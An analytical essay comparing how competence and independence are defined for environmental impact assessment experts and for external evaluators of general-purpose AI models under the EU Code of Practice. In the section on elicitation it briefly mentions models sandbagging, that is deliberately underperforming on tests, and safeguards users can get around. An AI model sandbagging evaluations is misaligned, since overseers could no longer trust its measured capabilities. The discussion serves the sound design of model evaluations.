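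The IES takes a similar view today. It says its members' work on EIAs is "too complex and diverse for any one definition of competence", and it objects to any system of registration or certification for the same reason. A general licensing scheme could also easily exclude people with local knowledge. The best person to assess a motorway through a particular wetland may be someone who has studied that wetland for years but has never worked on an EIA.

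Other practitioners wanted a definition because they feared what would happen without one. In IEMA's *DCLG ducks definition of competence in EIA*, Josh Fothergill, who led the institute's policy work on EIA, warned of a significant risk of delays and costs. (DCLG was the British ministry responsible for planning.) Delays are possible because the developer chooses its experts at the start, but the authority judges them only once it has the report. If the authority then decides that the ecologist was not competent, the developer may have to repeat surveys that depend on the season, and could lose a year. An opponent of the motorway could also challenge the ecologist's competence in court after the authority has accepted the report.

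IEMA's *What does the new EIA directive mean by 'competent expert'?* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that clients who need expert advice have no means of verifying who can give it. It asks when a competent person becomes an expert, and whether an expert can be incompetent. A client who hires a hydrologist usually lacks the knowledge to judge the hydrologist's work in detail.

The IES represents people whom a strict register might exclude, and IEMA might gain from a demand for certificates, since Haładyj gives it as her example of an independent certification agency. Despite these interests, their arguments are worth taking seriously, and they conflict less than they seem to. A licence can establish in advance that someone meets a general minimum, which would remove some of Fothergill's uncertainty, but not that the person is right for a particular wetland, which is what Sommer and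 the IES care about. The Directive does not prevent a Member State from setting a minimum for the lead author, as Poland does, and also requiring a statement covering the experts on each subject, which would go a little further than the British rule.

Until a country does so, developers can reduce the risk themselves by telling the authority whom they intend to use when they ask what the report should cover. The Directive does not oblige the authority to approve the names, and the authority's silence would not protect a developer in court. But if the authority objects to the ecologist at this stage, the developer can choose another before paying for two seasons of fieldwork.

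### What the Polish courts accepted

Polish courts have dealt with complaints about report authors for years, mostly under the law that set no requirements for them. In 2007 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw held that an author only had to give a name and did not have to be professionally competent or impartial towards the developer, so an opponent could not defeat a report by showing that its author had studied the wrong subject.

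Objectors could still challenge the content of the report, but the courts made this difficult. The Supreme Administrative Court said in 2009 that objections must have some support, for example an expert opinion documenting the report's defects. In several rulings from 2016 and 2017, courts held that an objector could in principle only challenge a report's findings with an equally complete analysis. Specialists with as much expertise as the report's authors had to prepare this counter-report, and its conclusions had to grossly contradict those of the original. In effect, objectors such as villagers opposing a motorway had to provide proof of expertise that the statute did not require from the company's authors.

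The Supreme Administrative Court held in 2013 that an authority need not re-examine environmental data with specialist knowledge of its own if it has an opinion that it considers reliable and complete. A complaint that the authority looked at the report too superficially can succeed only if someone raised specific objections to the report during the proceedings and the authority failed to address them. Objectors would therefore achieve little with a general remark that the experts seem unqualified, but the authority would at least have to answer an objection that the experts surveyed for bats in January, when the animals hibernate.

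None of these rulings, as Haładyj describes them, went in an objector's favour because the report's authors lacked competence. The rulings are weak evidence of what would happen under the present Directive, since for most of the period Polish law had no competence requirement for authors to breach. An objector can now rely on one. Where national law also requires a statement or declaration, an objector should be able to prove fairly easily that it is missing. Persuading a court that the experts described in a complete statement are not competent would be much harder, because neither the Directive nor, in the British case, the national regulations define the standard the court would have to apply.

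The new requirement may even make reports harder to challenge in court. Before 2017, Polish courts treated an EIA report as a private document whose contents were not presumed true. In May 2018 the Provincial Administrative Court in Gliwice held that a report counts as an expert opinion because its author must now show competence. The author does this by signing a declaration, so reports may have gained standing in court because of a form that nobody has to check.

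The threat of prosecution is supposed to make up for this. In another Polish judgment that Haładyj quotes, the court said that specialists who write opinions commercially can face charges of fraud or false testimony, even if they work for a private client rather than the authority. She doubts that this threat changes much, because she considers the Polish criminal justice system weak in environmental matters.

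## How the qualifications of AI model evaluators are established

A provider choosing an evaluator has more guidance than a developer choosing an ecologist. The first draft of the Code of Practice called only for "appropriate third-party evaluators", as The Decoder reported, a phrase about as vague as the Directive's "competent experts". The final text lists qualifications for the teams that test a model (Appendix 3.4) and for independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5). The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring outside evaluators, which it presented to experts in July 2026.

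### The lists in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5

Under Appendix 3.4, the provider must ensure that evaluation teams combine technical expertise with domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field in which the harm could occur. Samwald and colleagues give three indications that someone has one or both:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
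- having designed or developed a published method of model evaluation for the risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field whose knowledge carries over.

The drafters call these qualifications "indicative". A provider could therefore accept someone who has none of them if it had other good evidence of their expertise, and a PhD alone does not establish that someone is qualified. The requirement applies to the team as a whole, so a virologist and a software engineer can meet it together even if neither could alone.

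The allowance for new fields probably matters most for evaluators of loss-of-control risks. Many people have worked for three years in microbiology or network security, but far fewer have spent that long studying whether AI models evade human oversight.

Appendix 3.5 is shorter and stricter. An outside evaluator must:

- have significant domain expertise for the risk, and be skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations;
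- have appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

An evaluator must meet all of these requirements. It can meet the confidentiality requirement in an afternoon by signing an agreement, but a small organisation might need months to set up proper security, and developing expertise takes years. The appendix does not specify how many years, nor does it require a degree or an examination.

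### Whether Appendix 3.4 applies to outsiders

Samwald and colleagues do not state whether outside evaluators must also meet the qualification standard in Appendix 3.4, and their wording supports either answer. Appendix 3.4 refers to "the teams responsible for conducting the model evaluations" without limiting this to the provider's employees, and one clause mentions the staffing of independent external evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators conduct their tests "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes Appendix 3.4. However, Appendix 3.5 has its own definition of adequate qualification and refers back to Appendix 3.4 only for access, information, time and other resources. A lawyer could argue that the drafters would have mentioned qualifications there if they had wanted both standards to apply.

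The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Code's rules on who manages risk within a provider, shows how EU lawyers deal with questions of interpretation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions, the purpose of the rule, proportionality and *effet utile*, an EU law principle that favours the reading under which a rule has a practical effect.

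The purpose of the Code's measures probably decides how Appendix 3.4 should be read. Signatories recognise in the recitals that the measures should serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and an external test by a weaker team than the provider's own would contribute little to either.

In most cases the answer makes little difference, because Appendix 3.4 only gives indications and Appendix 3.5 requires both kinds of knowledge. It could matter with a large organisation, because the qualifications in Appendix 3.5 apply to the evaluator, which can be a whole company, while those in Appendix 3.4 apply to the team. A consultancy with a well-known biosecurity department might qualify on its reputation and then assign recent graduates to the evaluation. A provider can avoid this problem by asking who will do the work and checking those people against both lists.

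The provider may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that its staffing is adequate. But this clause is about the resources a team needs, and is hard to read as permission not to check the team's qualifications.

### What rigour demands of a tester

Evaluators need both kinds of knowledge because Appendix 3.1 requires their tests to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

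One way to test whether a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon is an uplift study. Volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one, some with the model's help and others without it. The tester then compares how many in each group succeed.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. It requires large enough groups. If the true success rates were 50 percent with the model and 30 percent without it, the tester would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With ten people in each group, a result of five successes against three could easily be due to chance. The tester also has to make sure that trained biologists are split evenly between the groups and that graders do not know which group the work came from.

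The same problem arises when the tester gives the model a set of questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that gets 12 out of 20 questions right scores 60 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 81 percent. With 240 right answers out of 400, the range narrows to between 55 and 65 percent. Adding questions does not make the score reliable if the questions were in the model's training data. To prevent this, testers can put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the files and exclude them from training.

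External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model will do outside the test. The tester should vary the test conditions and document how the test differs from the real world. External validity is probably the hardest part of the standard to meet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much beyond the specific settings of the test. In the same article, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the Code's vice-chairs, said that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

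Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so evaluators have to record details such as the model's exact version and settings. They can demonstrate reproducibility through peer review or by having someone else repeat the test independently. If the material is too dangerous to publish, they can share it securely with the AI Office.

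The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly advises evaluators to include estimates of uncertainty and to describe each evaluation separately, including how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. Elicitation is also a main subject of UK AISI's later guidance for third-party evaluators, which several institutes agreed on.

### The biologist and the engineer

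An experienced virologist who has never evaluated a model could wrongly conclude that it is harmless, because knowing about viruses would not help her draw out the model's full abilities or notice when a test understates them. She might ask a hundred well-chosen questions and get refusals or poor answers to most of them because she tested a version with safeguards that a determined user could get around, or one without the software tools such a user would give it. The model may also have deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must minimise the risk of such mistakes and at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse the model. They must also look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

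An engineer without biological knowledge might elicit the model's full capabilities but misjudge the results. The engineer could report an alarming score on textbook questions, although the real obstacle for an amateur is the laboratory work. Or the engineer could accept a protocol as correct because it is fluent and detailed, when a virologist would see that one of the steps ruins the sample.

The virologist has to help choose the questions, because she knows which steps usually stop amateurs, and the engineer has to tell her when the model's failure may be due to a fault in the test. Having her only read his report at the end would not correct all the problems. This is presumably why Appendix 3.4 asks for teams that combine the two kinds of knowledge.

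### The AI Office's scoring system

In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on what it should require of outside evaluators, and gave them nine days to apply. The AI Office would choose people and organisations that had carried out high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, had a good record of "thought leadership" on the subject, or both. Its examples of evaluations include uplift studies, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and white-box evaluations, which examine a model's internal workings. For thought leadership, it mentions prominent white papers, so an applicant could be selected for its writing without having tested a model.

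Members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators only had to state their membership and show a focus on the workshop's topic. They had joined the network by giving their consent at workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. The European Commission says more than 70 organisations attended the December workshop. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’*, reported that the Commission might use the network to create a shortlist of qualified reviewers. The Commission's public account of the 2026 workshop mentions criteria and scores, but no shortlist.

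The AI Office selected 20 organisations for the workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 took part. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission web page presenting the workshop report of 21 October, gives the aim as developing and communicating "(parts of)" a scoring system. The brackets suggest that the AI Office may not publish all of it. The system would score evaluators on qualification and independence. For qualification, the page mentions domain expertise and the evaluation skills needed to assess systemic risk, which closely matches the first requirement in Appendix 3.5. The page does not mention information security or confidentiality.

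The European Commission describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in the written report. The web page does not list the scoring levels, the criteria for reaching each level, or the individual objections and replies, so a provider would need the written report to predict how a candidate might score.

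The AI Office says the report gives its current views, which may change as the field develops, so a provider that relies on them should note which version it used. Signatories already have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments in case the AI Office asks, and those records would be a good place to explain briefly why an evaluator seemed qualified.

These views have uncertain legal weight. Signatories accept that the Code should be read in line with the AI Office's guidance on the AI Act, but a workshop report with provisional views may not count as guidance. A provider would still be unwise to ignore the report because, according to Mondaq, the AI Office's requests for information, including those about outside evaluation, are legally binding.

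Unlike a simple list, a scoring system could let a high mark for one quality make up for a low mark for another. A group of expert virologists who have never tested a model might have a respectable average, but they would not be adequately qualified under Appendix 3.5, which requires both expertise and evaluation experience. To be consistent with the Code, the AI Office would have to set a minimum mark for each.

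Asking experienced evaluators for advice was sensible, since few other people know the work well enough. But some of them will presumably be scored under the system they commented on, and established organisations stand to benefit from criteria that reward a long record.

### A biosecurity laboratory and an audit firm

Two hypothetical organisations offer to test a new model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The assessment of them uses the Code's criteria, not the AI Office's scores.

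| | Small biosecurity laboratory | Large audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Eight of its 12 staff have PhDs in virology or microbiology | No scientists in these fields; a team that tests clients' computer security |
| Evaluation experience | One small study of a chatbot | Reviews of companies' AI procedures; bias tests of banks' credit-scoring models |
| Information security | Strict control of samples, but staff share passwords and keep data on laptops | Written protocols that outside specialists check every year |
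| Confidentiality | Willing to sign an agreement | Signs such agreements routinely |

The laboratory does very well on the indicative list in Appendix 3.4, since most of its staff have a relevant PhD, but it is not adequately qualified under Appendix 3.5. One small study hardly makes it experienced in model evaluation, and its handling of data would worry any provider that had to share an unreleased model. The laboratory could fix its security with some money and a few months' work. It could also bring in experienced evaluation engineers, preferably as part of one team under one contract, because the Code does not clearly allow two evaluators to each supply half of the qualifications.

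The provider's engineers would be a poor substitute for the laboratory's own. The Code requires the provider to give evaluation teams engineering support, for example to find bugs. But if the provider's staff also chose the prompts and tools, the laboratory could not tell whether the tests had shown everything the model can do.

The laboratory's virologists may also know little about nerve agents or reactors, yet the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as a single systemic risk. The provider would have to find other specialists for those subjects or explain why testing biology alone was enough.

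The audit firm has the opposite problem. It easily meets the security and confidentiality requirements, but it lacks domain expertise, and most of its experience is the wrong type. NPR counts reviews of a company's safety protocols as a form of AI evaluation, but Appendix 3.5 requires experience in *model* evaluations. Testing a credit-scoring model for bias is closer to what the appendix requires, although such a model does one narrow task and testers don't have to elicit hidden abilities from it.

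The firm could hire a virologist. This would probably give it significant domain expertise if she helped to design the test and could overrule the engineers on questions of biology, but it would not if she only commented on the draft report. For cyber offence, the firm would be a much better candidate, because its security team has the domain expertise and would only need to learn how to evaluate models.

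A partnership between the two would not fully solve the problem either. The laboratory would bring expertise in biology and the firm would bring expertise in security, but their combined experience of testing general-purpose models would be limited to one small study.

The laboratory and the audit firm would also have to be independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, and this could easily happen to the laboratory. The audit firm might sell other services to the provider, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, advises against letting one organisation provide services to developers and later audit them.

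### What the closer definition gains

A provider can check a candidate evaluator against Appendix 3.5 before signing a contract, and if the candidate falls short, the provider knows what is missing and can ask for it. The Directive gives a motorway company no such list for choosing an ecologist. A more exact standard also makes criticism easier. A reviewer who thinks an AI evaluator was unqualified can point to a lack of evaluation experience, while someone who objects to the ecologist first has to argue about what "competent" means.

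The Code's definition also covers security and confidentiality, which Article 5(3)(a) does not mention. EIA experts need these less because the public can read and comment on their report, while AI evaluators may see an unreleased model and details of how to misuse it.

In their definition, Samwald and colleagues do not specify how much expertise is "significant" or how many evaluations make someone "experienced". They define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which leaves the provider to decide which security protocols meet that standard. The AI Office's scores could make these terms more precise.

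Neither of the Code's lists measures how good a person's earlier evaluations were. Finland objected to accrediting EIA experts because formally competent people already wrote almost all the reports, and the same objection would apply here if providers simply counted PhDs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends testing evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043:2023, an international standard for proficiency-testing schemes. In such a scheme, an organiser could give several evaluators the same model with a known dangerous ability and see which evaluators detect the ability. The paper also suggests periodic recertification, which the old Polish licence lacked, but acknowledges that no institutions yet exist to accredit or certify AI evaluators.

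### Whom the criteria might exclude

The experience requirement could keep out newcomers. Evaluators need access to advanced models to gain experience, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. The paper also cites surveys that found evaluation concentrated in well-resourced places and people from the Global South consistently underrepresented. A scoring system that gave many points for past work with leading providers would tend to preserve this pattern, while one that tested skill directly would give capable newcomers a better chance.

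The security requirement could exclude individual researchers. The Code allows a single person to be an independent external evaluator, but someone working alone would struggle to match a large firm's security protocols. It would make sense to require less of a researcher who only uses the model through an online interface than of one who handles its parameters, and the word "appropriate" in the requirement allows this.

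People with local knowledge could also be excluded, as the IES feared for EIA experts. Someone who has spent years tracking election rumours in one country may be the best judge of whether a model could manipulate voters there, even without a PhD or any experience of testing models. Appendix 3.4 would let a provider count those years as relevant work. Under Appendix 3.5, they could not be the sole evaluator, but they could join a team with the technical skill.

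Newcomers might gain their first experience through the free access to models after release, unless providers select only evaluators who already have such experience.

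## Independence, payment and the right to publish

Even a qualified evaluator has a reason to choose gentle tests or soften unwelcome findings if the provider supplies most of its income or could shut it out of evaluating the next model. The Code therefore requires outside evaluators to be "independent external" evaluators as well as qualified ones. Samwald and colleagues define this in the glossary as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider or any of its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be otherwise free from the provider's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations.

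### What the definition covers

The Code does not explain the three kinds of dependence, so a provider has to start from the ordinary meaning of the words. An evaluator depends on a provider financially if it could not easily manage without the provider's money. It depends operationally if it needs the provider's staff, systems or premises to keep working. Its management depends on the provider if the provider can appoint, direct or dismiss the people who run the evaluator, for example because the provider owns most of its shares.

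The Code prohibits dependence rather than all financial relationships, so a provider can still pay an evaluator. But it does not allow any dependence, so a provider cannot justify a moderate amount by pointing to the evaluator's quality.

Freedom from control is a separate condition. An evaluator with many other clients would fail it if the contract let the provider rewrite the conclusions. The definition requires this freedom "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The same glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so an evaluator with a spotless reputation but no conflict of interest policy arguably does not meet the definition.

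The definition covers only ties to the provider whose model is being evaluated. An organisation that relied on a rival company for its funding would not depend on the provider, but it might have a reason to judge the model too harshly. Only the organisation's conflict of interest policy would address this risk.

### Fees, credits, shares and former jobs

Suppose the 12-person biosecurity laboratory described earlier has an annual income of €2 million, including a fixed fee of €150,000 from a provider for testing one model. The laboratory could lose this 7.5 percent of its income without serious trouble, so the fee alone should not make it dependent on the provider.

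The terms of payment could still be a problem. If a third of the fee were due only after the provider accepted the report, the provider could use that last €50,000 to bargain over the wording. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an industry group's open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider with employee-like access, but the rule makes sense for any evaluator.

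If the provider supplied €1 million of the €2 million and then left, about half the staff could lose their jobs. It would be hard to call this "no financial dependence". The Code gives no percentage, so whether a share of 20 or 30 percent counts as dependence would be open to argument. A reviewer could ask how long the laboratory could pay its staff without the provider. Another laboratory might earn a third of its income from each of three providers. The definition applies to each provider separately, but a laboratory with a reputation for harsh findings could lose all three.

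Free model credits, which let the evaluator use a model without paying, are harder to judge. The Code obliges providers to give evaluators access and computing power, so credits that the laboratory uses up in the evaluation cannot count as dependence, or nobody would qualify. Credits for the laboratory's other research are closer to a gift. If all its software ran on the provider's model for free, the laboratory would have to rebuild much of its work once the provider withdrew the credits, which would make it operationally dependent too. One precaution is to count credits for other research as income at their market price. If the laboratory received €250,000 of them on top of the fee, the provider's share of its income would rise from 7.5 to almost 18 percent.

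A virologist at the laboratory who owns shares in the provider could lose money if her results delayed a launch. She does not depend on the provider in the usual sense, and the definition applies to the laboratory, as the evaluator, rather than to her. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* endorses a rule from earlier work by Stosz and colleagues that anyone who holds direct equity in a company, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it. Under this rule, the laboratory could keep the job and give the virologist other work. Reassignment would be a less convincing solution if the shareholder were the director who approves every report.

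Someone who left the provider six months ago no longer depends on its salary, so the definition does not exclude them outright. But they may still own its shares, have promised not to criticise it, or hope to go back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Moves from evaluator to provider are easier to overlook, but an engineer at the evaluator who wants a job at the provider next year has a reason to please it now. Long waiting periods would shrink the pool of qualified evaluators, which is already small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. As a compromise, an evaluator could let people who recently left the provider answer technical questions but keep them out of decisions about the conclusions.

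Ownership and other business ties can also compromise an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude organisations that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with those companies. *Key Institutional Considerations* would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law has restricted what financial auditors can sell to their audit clients since 2002. The paper reports that Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to spin out an evaluation practice. Whether that practice could evaluate Anthropic's own models under the Code would depend on who owns, directs and staffs it, and on how much other business Anthropic and Accenture do together.

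### The AI Office's criteria

The AI Office plans to score evaluators on independence as well as qualification. The European Commission says on the web page about its July workshop that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Influence is broader than dependence, since a client that supplies 15 percent of a laboratory's income may well influence it even if the laboratory could survive without the money. An evaluator could therefore lose marks for ties that the Code's definition allows.

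The web page mentions criteria for financial and management independence but gives no limit on a provider's share of income, no rule on shares or board seats, and no waiting period for former employees. A provider can still collect the facts such criteria would probably need: how much of the candidate's income it has supplied in recent years, who owns and directs the candidate, and which of the candidate's staff hold shares in the provider or used to work for it. A score also allows for degrees of independence, whereas the Code allows no dependence, so the AI Office would need to set a threshold below which an evaluator does not count as independent.

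The criteria are for evaluators whom providers engage. In its call for participants, the European Commission excluded the scientific panel and the independent experts it may appoint to evaluate models on its behalf from the workshop's subject. The AI Act has its own requirements for both groups, so a good score on the criteria does not necessarily qualify an evaluator to work for the Commission.

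### Experts who depend on the developer

The EIA Directive does not require experts to be independent. A motorway company can choose and pay its ecologist, be her only client or employ her, as long as she is competent. Member States can be stricter, but even the Dutch government, which stressed independence in 2013, expected it of the committee that reviewed the reports, not of the experts who wrote them.

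A company can seek a favourable report without asking for false data. It can pay for one season of bat surveys instead of two, or press the ecologist to call an effect "moderate" instead of "significant". If she refuses, it can hire someone else for its next road project. The Directive gives her no right to publish her draft or to tell the authority what the company removed from it.

It is hard to know how often this happens in Europe, because the pressure rarely shows in the finished report. The evidence is much better in a related field, where companies choose and pay the people who measure their pollution.

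### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of appointing and paying environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had needed an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

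The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Each audit team had four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

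All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions took part in the two-year experiment. The researchers chose half the plants in each region at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20 percent, but not when one would happen.
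- From the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the agencies back-checked a sample of these plants too, but did not use the results to monitor or reward the auditors. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

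Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of these readings were just below it. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent. The auditors' average readings also became more accurate. They had been 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the new arrangement raised them by 0.15 to 0.21, closing between half and 70 percent of the gap.

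Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an honest audit.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each arrangement, they found the same improvement, so the new arrangement had not simply attracted more honest firms. All the teams had to meet the same Gujarat requirements for degrees and certification, which were more detailed than the EIA Directive's competence requirements for experts. Auditors still reported falsely when the plant chose and paid them.

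The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect. Higher fees might have achieved little without checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

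### How far the result applies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries. For EIA, the main difference is that the Gujarat auditors measured existing pollution, so another team could repeat the measurement. An EIA report predicts the effects of a project that has not been built, such as a motorway, so no one can check the prediction before the authority gives consent. The authority could still back-check the data behind it, for example by asking another ecologist to repeat a sample of the bat counts. It would be much harder to check the original ecologist's judgement that losing a roost is not significant.

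The authorities may also differ. Gujarat's regulator reviewed most audits only as a formality because it did not believe them. An EIA authority that examines reports carefully and sends bad ones back would give consultants a stronger reason to be accurate. The experiment therefore does not show that European consultants distort their findings as often as the Gujarat auditors did.

AI companies usually choose and pay their own evaluators, just as firms in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But there is no legal limit on a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and two honest evaluators can get different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. If pay depended on agreement with a second evaluator, the better one could lose money for finding more. A fairer back-check would repeat the same test on the same version of the model and compare the records.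 Gujarat also had enough audit firms to compete strongly on price, but randomly assigning AI evaluators would achieve little if only two organisations could test for a particular risk.

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations and EIA reports in one respect, because they are expert judgements about an uncertain future. As *Key Institutional Considerations* recounts, banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the financial crisis of 2008, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this industry from 2011:

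- Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team made more accurate judgements than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades.
- Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

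The two studies suggest that payment can distort judgements as well as measurements, although neither was an experiment and the two agencies may have differed in other ways.

### Evaluators who need the next model

AI evaluators depend on providers for access as well as money. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not get access to the next model, and without access it has no work to do. This risk exists even if the provider never threatens to withhold access. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. NPR likewise reported that evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" without uniform rules.

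According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders cannot easily tell whether this affects the findings. Companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the companies can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Public information rarely shows whether anyone has softened or withheld a negative finding. It is therefore plausible that AI evaluators soften their reports, but nobody has measured this the way Duflo and colleagues measured false pollution readings.

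Evaluators may also be lenient for reasons other than money. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research that found much "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' employees. The two groups often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. Some psychologists doubt that auditors can be impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat auditors did become more truthful when their incentives changed, but an auditor who visits three times a year has less chance to make friends than an evaluator who works beside the provider's staff for months.

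The usual reply is that only providers can currently grant access to unreleased models, and few other organisations would pay for the tests. If every evaluator that hoped for future access counted as dependent, nobody would be left to appoint. Working without a fee does not remove this dependence, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the provider's permission and may have to accept limits on what it reports.

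This is a good argument for reading "operational dependence" narrowly, so that the ordinary need for access to a model does not disqualify an evaluator. It does not show that needing access has no effect on the findings. The argument is also weaker in the EU than elsewhere, because the Commission can now obtain access to models and appoint its own experts to evaluate them. Once a provider has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can test it without the provider's permission. For unreleased models, an evaluator could ask for a contract that covers the next two or three models and that the provider cannot end because of the findings.

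### Disclosure, rotation, assignment and pooled funds

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of auditors' financial relationships to be mandatory. The Code requires less. In the Model Report, a provider must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria" and describe the access and resources it gave. The measure on external reports does not mention the fee, the provider's share of the evaluator's income or earlier contracts. A provider could add these facts in half a page, and the AI Office could then judge how much weight the findings deserve, although the evaluator would still depend just as much on the provider's money.

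Rotation means changing evaluators after a fixed period so that they do not become too close to a client. The Gujarat rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but false reports were still common. As long as the plant chooses the next auditor, that auditor has the same reason to please it. An AI provider that rotated evaluators would also lose some of the time it saves by using a standing evaluator. Two standing evaluators for each risk could take turns, but few providers would find enough of them.

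If a third party assigns the evaluator, the provider can still pay but can no longer shop around for a lenient evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", and the firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the reviewer. The Code leaves providers to appoint AI evaluators, but it does not stop them from asking an outside body to pick one of several qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest standardising the terms on which companies engage auditors, a milder measure against shopping around.

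With a pooled fund, a provider would neither choose its evaluator nor pay it directly. Under the plan in *Key Institutional Considerations*, one body would decide which evaluators are qualified, while a separately governed administrator would collect money from the companies, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. The paper argues that AI companies should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know most about them. It compares this to the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 to support the review of their products. The table shows five other arrangements the paper considers.

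| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses or decides | Limitation as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American board that oversees auditors of public companies | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | The board inspects the auditors | The fees pay for oversight, not for the audits |
| British "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer | The regulator has to decide when a review is necessary |
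| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | The trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before one ends | The board needs Meta to add money periodically |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | A jointly funded secretariat and country programmes | Brands join voluntarily |
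| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The American government and vehicle makers | Committees that are independent of the sponsors | It needs some public money |

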